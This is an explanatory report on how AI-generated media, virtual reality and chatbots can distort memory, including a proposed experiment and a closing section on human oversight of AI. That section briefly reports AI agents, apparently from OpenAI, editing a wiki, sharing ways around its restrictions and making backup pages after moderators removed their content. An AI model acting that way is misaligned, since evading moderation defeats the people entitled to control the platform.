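The largest increases relative to a control group came from text. The ratios were 2.92 for the misleading chatbot and more than three for the chatbot interviewer, compared with 2.05 for video. These ratios can't be used to rank the formats, because they depend on how often controls make mistakes. Tripling a 10% error rate adds 20 percentage points, while doubling a 25% rate adds 25. Still, the ratios suggest that an AI's ability to reply to a person may matter at least as much as how much it can show them. A generated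 immersive experience could combine the two, but the comparisons above tested them only separately.

### Memory, belief and what participants knew

Nearly all these experiments report "false memories", but they measured different things. Sim and colleagues counted choices between two signs, while Chan and colleagues counted the false details people accepted and measured their confidence. Both methods record what people report about an event, but do not distinguish someone who can picture the robbers' car from someone who merely concludes that there must have been one.

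The 49% in *Face/Off* is further from memory in the strict sense, because "I've heard of it" is a claim of familiarity with a film, not a recollection of an event. The researchers also set the *Captain Marvel* remake in 2020, only a year after the real film came out, so some people may have been thinking of the original. The truth ratings that followed measure belief. Signing a statement about a gambler's cheating measures willingness to testify, which may reflect belief in the footage without any memory.

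Confidence and persistence are better evidence that some people in these studies really did misremember. People who had seen videos of edited images were more confident in their errors than controls, and people misled by the chatbot interviewer kept their errors for a week. *The AI Memory Gap* is the only one of these studies that focused on where a memory came from, but it concerned people's own work and involved no false information.

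The studies also differed in what participants knew. In *Face/Off*, they learned the real purpose only after answering the memory questions. In the experiment by Sim and colleagues, everyone received a statement about who had written the summary, and some were correctly told it was an AI. The newspaper column on the MIT studies reports that false memories form even when people know they are looking at AI-generated text and images.

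However, knowing that an AI made something is different from knowing that it contains errors. Even after a warning about errors, some students in Belli and colleagues' study still said they had seen a suggested detail. The study asked separately about the event and the later account, and an experiment with AI summaries could easily do the same. This would show how many of the people who chose the wrong sign believed they had seen it at the junction, and how many had only trusted the text.

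## Confusing virtual experiences with real ones

People might later remember an experience in a virtual reality headset as something that happened in the physical world, whereas an AI-made summary or picture gives them a false detail about something they have seen. Researchers have studied this source confusion since the 1990s, long before AI could generate the scenes. Most of their experiments used virtual objects and places that programmers built or a camera recorded.

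### The standard test

Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025), in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, review the five studies they knew of that tested whether people misremember virtual things as real, or the reverse. All five used much the same test. People looked at a mixture of real and virtual objects. Moments to two weeks later, the researchers asked them which objects they had seen, and whether each had been real or virtual. Someone who remembers an object but has no idea of its source will get the last question wrong half the time.

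The earliest of the five is *Virtual-Reality Monitoring* (Hoffman, Hullfish and Houston, 1995). In it, 24 people studied groups of four objects, such as cubes or half-cylinders, on a chessboard 12 feet across. Some of the objects were real, some appeared in a headset, and some were only imagined from written directions. In the memory test, participants labelled each arrangement as real, virtual, imagined or new. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

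Participants also rated their memories. Memories of real and imagined arrangements differed on 11 features, such as visual detail and vividness, but memories of real and virtual arrangements differed on only five. People remembered the real objects more clearly and with more certainty, but remembered the virtual ones as more colourful. They reported about the same sense of presence for both. If people use such features to work out where a memory came from, as in the source monitoring framework, they have fewer clues for telling a virtual scene from a real one than for telling an imagined scene from a real one. However, people who felt more present did not make more errors. Hoffman and colleagues thought the scores were too low and too variable to settle whether presence causes confusion.

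Hoffman and three colleagues followed this up with everyday objects in *Virtual Reality Monitoring* (2001). They proposed the method as a "sort of Turing test of how convincing the virtual world is", since people should misremember a better simulation as real more often.

### How often people mix them up

Rubo and colleagues compared a headset with an ordinary monitor, using 30 animal figurines and a 3D computer model of each. An animal could appear as the real figurine on a table, a model in the headset or a model on the monitor. In each of six rounds, the 19 participants saw half of the animals in one of these forms and half in another, for five seconds each. Straight after each round, they looked at pictures of all 30 animals and said which of the two forms they had seen each one in.

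| What participants had to tell apart | Wrong answers | Virtual animal remembered as real | Real animal remembered as virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and reality | 10.8% | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Headset and reality | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Headset and monitor | 25.6% | – | – |

The gap of about six points between the first two rows was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. Assuming that every error was a wrong guess and that half of all guesses were right, participants had lost track of the source for about a third of the animals when they had to tell headset from reality, and for just over a fifth when they had to tell monitor from reality. So a headset is harder to tell from reality than a monitor is. But participants confused the headset with the monitor most of all, which suggests that their memories of the headset were still more like memories of a screen than of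 a real table.

These percentages are a poor guide to everyday life, because some features of the experiment made the task harder and others made it easier. The same 30 animals appeared in every round, so participants might see an animal on the real table and, a few minutes later, have to remember that this time it had been in the headset. The virtual table and room were copies of the real ones, so the surroundings gave no clue. But participants knew they would have to say where they had seen each animal, so they could try to memorise it, which people using a headset for work or fun don't do. They also answered within minutes.

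Participants were generally more accurate when they were more confident, but this link was less reliable for animals they had seen in virtual reality. Among the more confident half of their answers, errors were most common for these animals. Some people were therefore quite sure that they had seen a real figurine when they had seen only the virtual model. These confident errors matter more than the overall error rate to anyone judging another person's account, because confidence is one of the few things a listener can go by.

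Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or Virtual?*, confirmed in a laboratory study of 29 people that source confusion still occurs with current headsets. They also found that people distinguish virtual memories from real ones partly by relying on assumptions about what the technology can do, for example that a badly rendered object must have been virtual.

According to Petiot and colleagues, error rates in the four headset studies ranged from 17% to 27%. The study by Rubo and colleagues is at the bottom of that range, although its equipment was far better than anything available in 1995. The studies differ too much in their tasks and delays to show a trend, and their samples of 24, 19 and 29 people are too small to show who is most prone to these errors or which features of a headset cause them. They do establish that people sometimes misremember whether an experience was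 virtual or real, even when they knew at the time.

### Handling the objects

Augmented reality adds virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings. In *Remembering the physical as virtual* (2015), participants looked at a monitor with a camera mounted behind it. The monitor showed either a 3D-printed object with an unusual shape or a virtual version of it. Participants then looked at photographs of the printed objects and judged whether they had originally seen each one in physical or virtual form. They were right for 60% of the photographs, not much better than guessing.

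Accuracy rose from 60% to 73% when participants could manipulate the object using a hand-tracking device. Moving an object presumably gives a person more to remember about it, including how it responded. But this experiment did not use a headset, and even the physical objects appeared on a screen, so the virtual and physical objects looked more alike than they would in most situations.

Rubo and colleagues also tested the effect of handling objects and found none. In some rounds, participants could pick up the real figurines, move the headset models with a controller, or turn the models on the monitor with arrow keys. The researchers reasoned that handling a virtual object adds sensory detail, which could make the memory seem more real or make it more precise and so easier to trace to its source. These effects may have cancelled out, or 19 participants may have been too few to detect a difference.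 There was also less room for errors to decrease than in the 2015 experiment.

Neither experiment supports the idea that acting in a virtual scene makes the scene harder to distinguish from reality. But both tested only brief handling of single objects, which is very different from spending half an hour doing things in a virtual place.

### Which way the errors run

A person who remembers a virtual object as real has a false memory of something in the physical world, which is what people fear from implantation. The reverse error, remembering a real experience as simulated, is also a source confusion. It could do harm, for instance if a witness dismissed something real as part of a demonstration, but it doesn't make anyone remember a real event that never happened.

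Petiot and colleagues reviewed five studies. In three of them (the 2001 study, the 2015 study and the one by Bonnail and colleagues), people called real objects virtual more often than they called virtual objects real. The other two, by Hoffman and colleagues in 1995 and Rubo and colleagues in 2021, found no significant difference between the two kinds of error.

Researchers call this the "it-had-to-be-virtual effect". The proposed explanation is that people believe memories of virtual objects are weaker than memories of real ones, so they conclude that a faintly remembered object was virtual. If this is right, it offers some protection against implanted memories. People will tend to recognize a faintly remembered headset scene as virtual, and only an unusually vivid one is likely to be mistaken for real.

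This protection may be partly a product of the test. If a virtual object is twice as likely as a real one to leave a faint memory, and half of the objects in an experiment are virtual, two out of three faint memories will be of virtual objects. "Virtual" is then the better guess. But for someone who encounters only one thing in a hundred through a headset, only about 2% of faint memories will be of virtual things, so "real" is a much better guess. The wording of the test also reminds people that an object may have been virtual. Someone who vaguely recalls a coffee shop a month after seeing it through augmented reality glasses has no such reminder, and may never consider that it could have been virtual.

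It is also unclear whether virtual memories are weaker than real ones. In Kunapuli, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene*, participants wore a see-through headset in an office that contained 16 physical and 16 virtual objects. In each of eight 45-second rounds, they found and selected objects from a list. They took a surprise memory test after the fourth round and an announced one after the eighth. The tests covered objects that had not been on the lists. Participants recalled the virtual objects more accurately than the physical ones, mainly when the objects were medium-sized or large, or did not belong in an office. The effects were small.

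An experiment by Ceccato and colleagues points the other way. They showed people an office in real life, in virtual reality or in ordinary pictures, and those who saw the real office remembered it best. But they compared people in different surroundings, whereas participants in the 2026 experiment had both real and virtual objects in front of them and could attend to one kind at the expense of the other.

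Attention seems to be a large part of the explanation. Earlier experiments asked people to search only for virtual targets, and they remembered few of the physical objects around them. In *On the Go with AR*, Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025) had participants walk through an indoor space looking for glowing "gems", some physical and some virtual. Participants were then given a surprise list of 12 objects and asked which had been present and whether those were physical or virtual. Their memory for the two kinds of object was more balanced than in the earlier experiments. If memory follows attention, a scene's designer can make its virtual parts the most memorable, and a person who assumes that vivid memories are real would mistake those parts for real ones.

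### Better graphics

People who recognize memories of virtual experiences by their poor rendering will lose that clue as rendering improves. Hoffman and colleagues predicted in 1995 that the cues to a memory's source would diminish as the technology's flaws did. Bonnail and colleagues warn that increasing realism could make users vulnerable to memory errors and manipulation.

Kim and colleagues, who used Microsoft's HoloLens 2, write that users of such see-through headsets can still always tell real objects from virtual ones while looking at them. The displays still have a narrow field of view and poor colour, and they have trouble showing anything black because they work by adding light to the scene. Headsets that cover the eyes avoid some of these problems because they replace the whole view.

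Spatial layout may already be a weak clue to whether a remembered place was real or virtual. *Comparatively Testing the Effect of Reality Modality on Spatial Memory* (2024) tested people on a memory task in a real place, seen through a headset's cameras, and in a virtual copy made by scanning that place. It found no significant difference in performance or in how immersed people felt. Everyone wore a headset throughout, so the experiment cannot show how either version compares with seeing a place directly.

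The prediction that better graphics will cause more confusion is still untested, as Petiot and colleagues know of no study that has varied the visual flaws in virtual objects and measured the effect on source memory. The case for it rests on theory and on what participants say about how they tell virtual memories from real ones. Better graphics would also leave other clues that an experience was virtual. Rubo and colleagues mention the feel of the equipment on the head and their participants' inability to see their own bodies in the virtual room. Lightweight glasses worn all day would remove much of this, along with the memory of putting on a headset.

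Petiot and colleagues expect accidental flaws to matter less and less, so they plan to test visual marks that designers add on purpose.

### Seeing oneself in the scene

Mistaking one object for another is a minor error compared with remembering a whole event that never happened. Segovia and Bailenson's 2009 experiment on children is the closest headset equivalent of the implantation studies. It also compares imagining with seeing, which the research on imagination inflation makes necessary.

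The researchers randomly assigned 55 preschool and elementary school children to four groups. One group imagined doing something they had never done. In immersive virtual reality, a second group watched a simulation of another child doing it, and a third watched simulations of themselves doing it. The fourth group sat idle. The researchers questioned each child before the session, immediately afterwards and again about five days later.

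Among the elementary school children, those who had imagined the action and those who had watched themselves do it formed significantly more false memories than those who had sat idle. Watching another child did not have a significant effect. This suggests that seeing oneself matters, not just seeing the event in a headset. It also fits the earlier findings on doctored videos of participants.

The preschool children were about equally likely to form false memories in all four conditions. They may have been so suggestible that repeated questioning alone was enough, and the headset added little. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference at that age, because dividing 55 children among four conditions and two age groups leaves about seven in each.

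Even the main result is fragile. After the researchers corrected for the unequal spread of scores, the difference between the elementary school children who saw themselves and those who sat idle was significant immediately afterwards (p = 0.03), but not quite significant five days later (p = 0.06). The headset and an ordinary imagination exercise both produced more false memories than sitting idle, but the study does not clearly show that either was more effective than the other. A parent or interviewer can produce the same effect by asking a child to picture the event.

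Children are more easily misled than adults, so the result may not apply to adults. An adult who sees a convincing likeness of themselves in a place they have never visited knows far more than a child would about their own life that contradicts the scene. None of the headset studies described here has tested whether adults come to remember a complete virtual event as part of their real past, and the fear of implanted memories depends on this happening.

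Rubo and colleagues cite an experiment by Bréchet and colleagues in which adults who saw a virtual body as their own remembered the objects in a virtual scene better. Rubo and colleagues suggest that this could make the memory harder to tell from a memory of a real experience. This is a hypothesis, since better memory for a scene could equally include better memory of where it came from.

### Witnessing an event in a headset

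Green, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality Provides an Eyewitness Experience That Is Similar to Real Life*, tested memory for an event rather than objects. Two actors walked into a university lecture, argued with the lecturer about their grades for about two minutes and knocked things to the floor on their way out. A hidden 360-degree camera filmed the scene. The analysis included 47 students who saw it live and were meant to think the dispute was real. Another 47 people watched the recording on a monitor, and 47 more watched it in a headset. About ten minutes later, everyone answered questions about the scene.

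| | Live | Headset | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being there (out of 5) | 3.23 | 3.04 | 2.23 |
| How lifelike it seemed (out of 5) | 4.28 | 3.82 | 3.43 |
| Accuracy when describing the event freely | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on specific questions | 68% | 59% | 63% |

The headset group felt almost as present in the room as the people who were actually there, but the live event seemed significantly more lifelike. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, although the live group wrote down about a third fewer details, perhaps because they wrote by hand during a lecture.

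The comparison has some weaknesses. Everyone in the live group was a final-year psychology student, while the other groups were more varied, and some of the live group may have compared notes. The headset group also knew they were watching a recording, and ten minutes later nobody would have forgotten wearing a headset. Green and colleagues say viewers are unlikely to believe that events in virtual reality are real.

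The study therefore shows that a headset can give people an accurate memory of an event and a strong feeling of having been there, which people normally rely on in part to recognize a memory as their own experience. It doesn't show that anyone confuses watching an event in a headset with attending it. Showing that would require asking people months later whether they had attended the lecture or only watched it, and the five studies of objects used delays of two weeks at most.

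Experiences in virtual reality may have lasting effects in the physical world. In phobia treatment, for example, people who get used to heights on a virtual tower tend to be less afraid of real ones. Rubo and colleagues speculate that memory partly treats the virtual experience as real. But a virtual experience could reduce fear without being misremembered as real, just as reading about spiders might make someone less afraid of them.

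### Misinformation about a virtual event

Memories of virtual events can also be changed afterwards, as the cannabis experiment mentioned earlier shows. In *Cannabis increases susceptibility to false memory* (2020), 64 healthy volunteers received the drug or a placebo, without knowing which. They then went through two virtual reality scenarios, as the witness in one and the perpetrator in the other, and received misinformation about them. The researchers tested everyone again a week later, when they were sober, and reported that the drug's effect was mostly confined to the period of intoxication.

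*False Memories in the Field* (Kloft, 2022) tested visitors to a music festival with a virtual crime scenario. Visitors who had slept less were more open to suggestion about what they had witnessed and more likely to wrongly say yes to neutral questions. Visitors who had used cannabis or amphetamines made more errors on the neutral questions. The visitors chose how much to sleep and which drugs to take, so other differences between them may explain some of these results.

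In both studies, people experienced an event in virtual reality and received false information about it afterwards. The results show that misinformation can distort memories of a virtual event, as it can memories of films and slides. Neither study tested the reverse, in which someone witnesses a real event and then sees a false version of it in a headset, like the witness to the fire at the warehouse with the open loading door.

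### Being told that a virtual experience never happened

Otgaar, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Believing Does Not Equal Remembering*, tried to make people doubt a virtual experience they had actually had. In the study, 130 psychology students spent about 25 seconds walking through each of six virtual places, such as a park, a pub and an airport. The next day they rated how strongly they believed they had experienced each place and how well they recollected it.

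A week later, the researchers challenged most of them about one of the six places, chosen at random. The experimenter told one group that the video recordings showed they had never been there and had visited a different place instead. Another group saw a recording doctored to replace the original place with the other one. A third group got both the claim and the doctored recording, and a control group got neither.

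Belief fell sharply in the group that heard it from the experimenter, and further in the group that also got the doctored recording. The recording alone did not lower belief significantly. Recollection did not change significantly in any group. As a result, 20 of the 31 people in the combined group who completed the study had a nonbelieved memory, compared with three of the 34 in the control group.

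The exact number of nonbelieved memories depends on the definition. The researchers counted a memory as nonbelieved when a person rated their recollection at least two points above their belief on a seven-point scale, and 16 people met this standard before anyone had challenged them. Some may have been unsure whether they had "in fact" experienced a place that was only virtual, but the difference between the groups is too large for this to explain.

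A person's word had more effect than a recording. Otgaar and colleagues suggest that people prefer to check their memories by asking someone else because it is quick and easy. They also acknowledge that stronger false evidence might have had as much effect. An experimenter presented the recording, so the experiment could not fully separate the evidence from the person who supplied it. The researchers suggest having a computer present it in future studies.

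Like the earlier work with doctored videos of simple actions, the experiment indicates that belief in an event is easier to change than recollection of it. Someone may therefore go on picturing a scene after being persuaded that a true memory of it is false, or after correctly learning that the memory came from a headset.

The experiment also came close to testing whether false memories can be implanted in adults. The researchers told participants that they had visited a particular virtual place when they had not, and showed some of them a recording of it. But the analysis covers only the places participants had visited, so it does not show whether anyone came to remember the place they had not visited.

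## Whether the findings carry over to immersive scenes generated by AI

Programmers or camera crews made the virtual scenes in the headset experiments. AI models can now make such scenes on request, so far more people can produce them and tailor them to a particular viewer. The evidence on memory comes from older material, so applying it to generated scenes is still an inference.

### What AI can generate in late 2026

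The models that do this are called world models because they predict how a scene will look and behave as someone moves through it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its latest one, Genie 4, in October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a real-time simulation with its own sound and natural human movement. Users start from text or an image. They can then type requests to change the weather or add people, and the characters' conversation adapts as the scene changes, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google opened the model to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

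Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, but objects and details gradually change in longer sessions. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists examples that viewers spotted in Google's own demonstrations, such as a castle tower that changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet. These are casual observations, and nobody has published a systematic count of such errors.

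World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that rebuilds real places from photographs. Given one picture of a garden, it reproduced the garden and invented the surroundings. When it was also given pictures of the cottage next door and the main house, the whole scene was accurate. The company says two or three photographs are typically enough. Atlas can also produce up to a minute of high-resolution video. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) announced the public release of an earlier model, which exports its worlds as 3D files. Developers can load these files into the software that runs games and headsets, so putting a generated place into a headset requires no further advance in AI. Glasses that add generated objects to the wearer's surroundings are still limited by their displays.

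Other products generate likenesses of real people. Users of OpenAI's app Sora recorded their face, said a few numbers and turned their head. They could then make videos of themselves doing whatever they described. Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Longreads, reports that a million people downloaded the app in five days and that OpenAI closed it after six months. Chatbots can also imitate a particular person, including someone who has died.

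### Interfering before, during and after

Bonnail and colleagues sorted the scenarios from their workshops on extended reality (their umbrella term for virtual and augmented reality) by when the manipulation happens. In six of the 22 scenarios that the experts discussed in depth, it happens while a person takes in an event. In two it happens just before the person recalls the event, and in 14 during recall.

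Suppose someone wearing augmented reality glasses watches a warehouse burn while software in the glasses highlights the fire engines and blurs everything else, including an open loading door. In a similar workshop scenario, an AI system chooses what the wearer should remember. The witness to the fire ends up with a weak memory of the door, which is forgetting rather than a false memory. But like a tired or drunk witness, they have less to compare with a false account later. If the glasses had instead shown a shut door over the open one, the witness would correctly remember what they saw but have a false belief about the building.

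A week later, on the wearer's way to an interview, the glasses cover the burnt building with a generated picture of an ordinary street, which removes a cue that might have brought back details of the fire. The workshop scenarios of this kind are also meant to cause forgetting, usually by hiding things.

During the interview, the witness puts on a headset and walks through a generated reconstruction in which the door is shut. Of the three manipulations, this one is most likely to create a false memory, because it supplies false information after the event. Some evidence from virtual reality supports this. Bonnail and colleagues cite an experiment by Cuperus and colleagues in which altered virtual replays changed how people remembered their own sports performance and how competent they felt. Exercise is very different from a crime or an accident, but the participants did see an altered version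 of something they had done.

Thirteen of the 22 scenarios were meant to help, and in six of them people manipulated themselves, for example to cope with trauma. For the harmful scenarios, Bonnail and colleagues describe three ways the manipulation could happen. An attacker could install malicious software, a carer or someone else with authority over the user could control the device, or the user could agree to be influenced in exchange for a free service.

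When the workshops took place, the manipulations during recall were hard to carry out because somebody had to build a three-dimensional copy of a past event and then alter it. A model that rebuilds a place from a few photographs removes much of that work.

### What users report

Interviews with people who use generated media give some idea of what these experiences are like and can suggest what to test. They can't show how often something happens or what caused it, because they have no control groups and the people interviewed chose to use the technology and knew what the interviewers were interested in.

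Requarth talked to two Sora users. Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years, made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting the dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said. Elena Piech, a producer of immersive entertainment, watched a video of herself looking out over a futuristic city and afterwards had a sense of its three-dimensional layout, which she did not get from the sets of a television series. A video that Deutsch made of the two of them jet-skiing made her feel a little as if they had spent time together.

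Neither user believed that the events had happened, so these are at most faint nonbelieved memories, and Deutsch's lasted only a moment. Requarth links the feelings to particular brain regions, but the two users only described what they felt, and nobody scanned their brains.

Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used chatbots to simulate someone who had died, usually a parent or grandparent. Users chose what to tell the chatbot (one woman left out private family matters), corrected it when it sounded wrong and gradually built an idealised version of the person. Another woman felt that her memories of her grandmother had become stronger. With longer use, "memories" from conversations with the chatbot began to blur with older memories of the real person.

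That blurring is the closest of these reports to source confusion, but the interviews don't show how far it went. A user who had told only the chatbot about a new job would be confused about the source of the memory if they came to believe that their grandmother had known about the job before she died. Fondly remembering the chat as "telling grandma" would not be enough. An interviewer could check by asking when each conversation took place and comparing the answer with the date of death.

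In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people in Australia use an AI tool to edit photographs of their own past, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. The participants cared more about whether a picture matched how the moment had felt than about whether it was accurate. They changed backgrounds freely but treated faces as off limits. They reconstructed older photographs slightly more, though the study is too small to show whether this is a general pattern. Wu and colleagues warn that editing could change what people remember, but the study did not test the participants' memories afterwards. Any such change would mostly affect the surroundings, which people feel free to alter and where mistakes are easy to miss.

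### Does a scene do more than a sentence?

AI-generated scenes may be more dangerous partly because they cost less to make. In the experiments on childhood memories, researchers interviewed relatives, wrote a story for each participant or pasted faces into photographs by hand. Immersive scenes cost even more. In February 2026, Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford, described navigable worlds made from a flat image as a commodity available to anyone with a credit card, although Google's model at the time cost $250 a month and stopped after 60 seconds.

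Lower costs make attempts to implant false memories more common, but not more likely to work. Text costs even less to produce than immersive scenes, and neither the comparison with invented film remakes nor the pooled implantation studies showed that adding pictures to text makes it more effective. Someone who wanted to plant a memory might therefore do as well with a chatbot. Falling costs matter for immersive scenes in particular only if the scenes have an effect that words do not, such as leaving a feeling of having been there.

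### One's own face and one's own kitchen

Generated scenes can include the viewer's own face, home and past. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because the headset experiment with children and the research using doctored videos of adults both suggest that seeing oneself strengthens the effect.

Plausibility still limits which false memories can be implanted. Loftus told Requarth that someone who saw a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison would know they had never been there. Personal material helps a deceiver get around this limit, because an ordinary evening in one's own living room is plausible. Piech found the Sora videos set in her apartment more unsettling than the fantastic ones. The app had inferred what the room looked like from the background of her face recording and got it, in her words, "65 percent there".

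The missing 35% can reveal that a scene is generated, because Atlas invents whatever its photographs do not show. A person who cooks in a kitchen every day will notice a window on the wrong wall, but someone who last saw that kitchen at age six probably won't. The danger is therefore likely to be greatest for places people knew long ago or visited once, which fits the finding that false events from early childhood are easier to implant than later ones.

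### Seeing it again

Users can revisit a generated scene as often as they like, and it can change each time. In laboratory studies, repetition strengthened both the misinformation effect and false memories of actions that participants had imagined. Loftus told Requarth that her family's house burned down when she was in high school and a magazine printed photographs of the fire. After looking at them repeatedly over the years, she has trouble remembering anything that isn't in them. Because the fire was real, her example shows how a record can crowd out other memories, not how it can create a memory of something that never happened.

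The two-minute limit on consistent scenes offers little protection here, because the suggestion in the mall studies was only a short written story.

A better protection is that the user has to put on a headset or sit down at a screen each time, and this unusual context may become part of the memory. In some experiments people recalled things less well after switching between virtual and physical surroundings, which suggests that they store the medium along with the content, but other experiments found no such effect. Repetition might weaken this protection, since someone who has seen a scene 20 times may remember it without remembering any particular viewing. Requarth similarly argues that the memory of making a Sora video could fade before the memory of what it showed. Nobody has tested this with generated scenes.

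### Fewer flaws, and different ones

Bonnail and colleagues (2024) identified poor rendering as a clue that helps people recognise memories of virtual reality, and photorealistic scenes remove that clue. People may also keep assuming for some years that virtual scenes look crude, and so mistake a memory of a realistic one for a memory of a real event.

Participants in the earlier headset studies made source errors even though they knew they were wearing a headset, which weakens the usual objection that this knowledge protects users. However, those participants had to keep track of many similar objects, and a striking afternoon in a virtual city gives users more cues to where the memory came from.

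Generated scenes have flaws of another kind. Each frame looks like a photograph, but between frames a tower changes shape or a rider gains a helmet. These changes would be excellent clues that the scene is not real, but people may often miss them because they tend not to notice changes where they are not looking. Some virtual reality software deliberately uses this tendency to rearrange a scene without the user noticing. Li and Lan's interviews with people who used chatbots imitating the dead suggest that whether users treat a flaw as a clue also depends on what they want. For many interviewees, a chatbot's mistake was a sharp reminder that they were not talking to the dead person, but one man attributed his chatbot's lapses to his uncle's advanced age.

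Together, these arguments make it likely that a generated scene can change people's memory of details, as pictures, summaries and conversations already do. They give much weaker support to the claim that immersion makes the effect larger, and even weaker support to the claim that adults will come to remember whole generated events as part of their lives.

### An experiment that would test it

No published experiment appears to have measured what adults remember after exploring an AI-generated scene. The closest experiments showed AI-generated video on a flat screen, used headset scenes that people had programmed, or tested children. A good test would present the same content in different media and wait long enough for people to forget that they saw it in a headset. It would then ask separately whether they believe the event happened, whether they remember it, and where they think the memory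 came from.

An experiment could start with a real event that the researchers can check. Each volunteer would visit an unfamiliar building and do 12 small tasks, such as watering a plant or signing for a parcel, picked at random from a list of 20. Cameras would record the visit, so nobody would have to rely on a relative's memory of it.

Two days later, the volunteers encounter four of the eight tasks they did not do, and the other four serve as the comparison. One group reads a description of each task, another imagines doing it, a third explores a generated version of the building on a laptop, and a fourth explores the same version in a headset. All four groups spend the same amount of time on this. In each group, two of the tasks feature the volunteer and two feature a stranger, to test the effect of seeing oneself. The researchers truthfully tell the volunteers that an AI model made the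 material, but not whether it matches the visit. They prepare the scenes in advance and record every session, because the model might otherwise change details from one person to the next.

Half of the volunteers take a memory test the next day and the other half after three months. Nobody takes it twice, because answering once could change later answers. They first describe the visit in their own words, before any question reminds them that some of what they saw was virtual. Next they rate how strongly they believe they did each of the 20 tasks and how well they recollect doing it. Last, they say where they came across each task, and they can choose more than one source. The main result is how often people report recollecting a task they never did, minus the rate for the tasks that never came up again.

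The study would have to be large. Suppose 15% of people who read about a task falsely remember doing it, compared with 25% of people who saw it in a headset. With one answer per person, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Four groups and two delays would bring the total to about 2,000 people, far more than any earlier headset study had. Testing each person on several tasks would reduce that number somewhat.

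If the headset group made more errors than the laptop group, immersion would add to the effect. If neither group made more errors than the readers, the danger would come from the false content rather than the scene. The headset group might also make the fewest errors, at least on the next day, because the headset is so memorable. An increase in their errors after three months would then show that this protection wears off.

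Misremembering watering a plant is minor, so a second study would have to test adults over several sessions, using a whole childhood event that relatives say never happened. That would raise larger ethical problems. Researchers cannot tell volunteers which events were false until the last test, so some people might live with a false memory for three months. Correcting it afterwards may only partly work, since in the study with spliced recordings, correction reduced people's belief in the event more than their memory of it. The events should therefore be mild, and volunteers should agree beforehand that some material may be inaccurate. The researchers should delete the face scans when the study ends and contact people again months later to ask what they still remember.

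## Where human oversight of AI depends on memory

A false memory can distort a decision about an AI system only if the decision relies on what someone remembers, and often it doesn't. For example, an engineer can check a log to see which files an agent deleted. The risk arises only when overseers have no log, or don't read it, and also encounter AI-generated accounts of events.

### What overseers look up and what they recall

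The table sorts six common tasks by the information the overseer uses. The sorting is inferred from what each task involves, because nobody seems to have measured how much overseers rely on memory.

| Task | What the overseer mostly works from | What still rests on recollection |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | The current display and its alerts | What the system did earlier in the session |
| Scoring outputs | The output and the written criteria | How the overseer judged similar outputs before |
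| Approving actions | The request on the screen | What the agent has already done, and with whose permission |
| Shift handover | Notes and logs | Anything the outgoing overseer did not write down |
| Incident interviews | What the witness tells the investigator | Nearly everything, unless the investigator brings records |
| Testimony | The witness's account and the exhibits | What the witness saw, understood and intended |

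Live monitoring mainly strains working memory, which holds information for seconds and is not the kind of memory that most false-memory experiments test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person following an agent has to keep track of its plan, goals, current state and earlier actions while new material arrives faster than anyone can read it. A monitor who loses track has usually forgotten something or never noticed it, which is an omission rather than a false memory.

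Overseers may remember very little about the actions they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. If someone later asks why they allowed a particular step, they have only a weak memory to compare with anyone else's account, like the tired witnesses in the sleep experiments.

When one overseer hands over to another, the new one works from whatever the last one wrote. *MemoSync* (2026) proposes that coding agents with persistent memory keep shared records, so that developers can resume oversight during a task or after it. The new overseer would then not have to rely on a colleague's memory, but would start from notes written by the agent they are supervising.

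Interviews and testimony depend most on memory, because computers log what a system did but seldom what a person noticed or understood. Records may be enough to show what the AI itself did. In 2026, AI agents that seemed to come from OpenAI edited a wiki, shared ways to get around its restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their content. The evidence was incomplete, but none of it came from anyone's memory. Public server logs linked much of the traffic to the cloud service that OpenAI uses. The Next Web called this link suggestive but not conclusive, and gave more weight to the pattern of the edits.

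### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text with the July 2026 amendments. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

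Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 does not mention memory. It deals with oversight while a system is in use, so it leaves out interviews and testimony after an incident, the two tasks that depend most on recollection.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds less protection if both people have read the same inaccurate AI summary of the case.

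The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* identifies problems in enforcing the duty to make overseers aware of their bias. It also argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about other causes of over-reliance, such as a system's design and the context in which people use it.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

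### Remembering what the AI contributed

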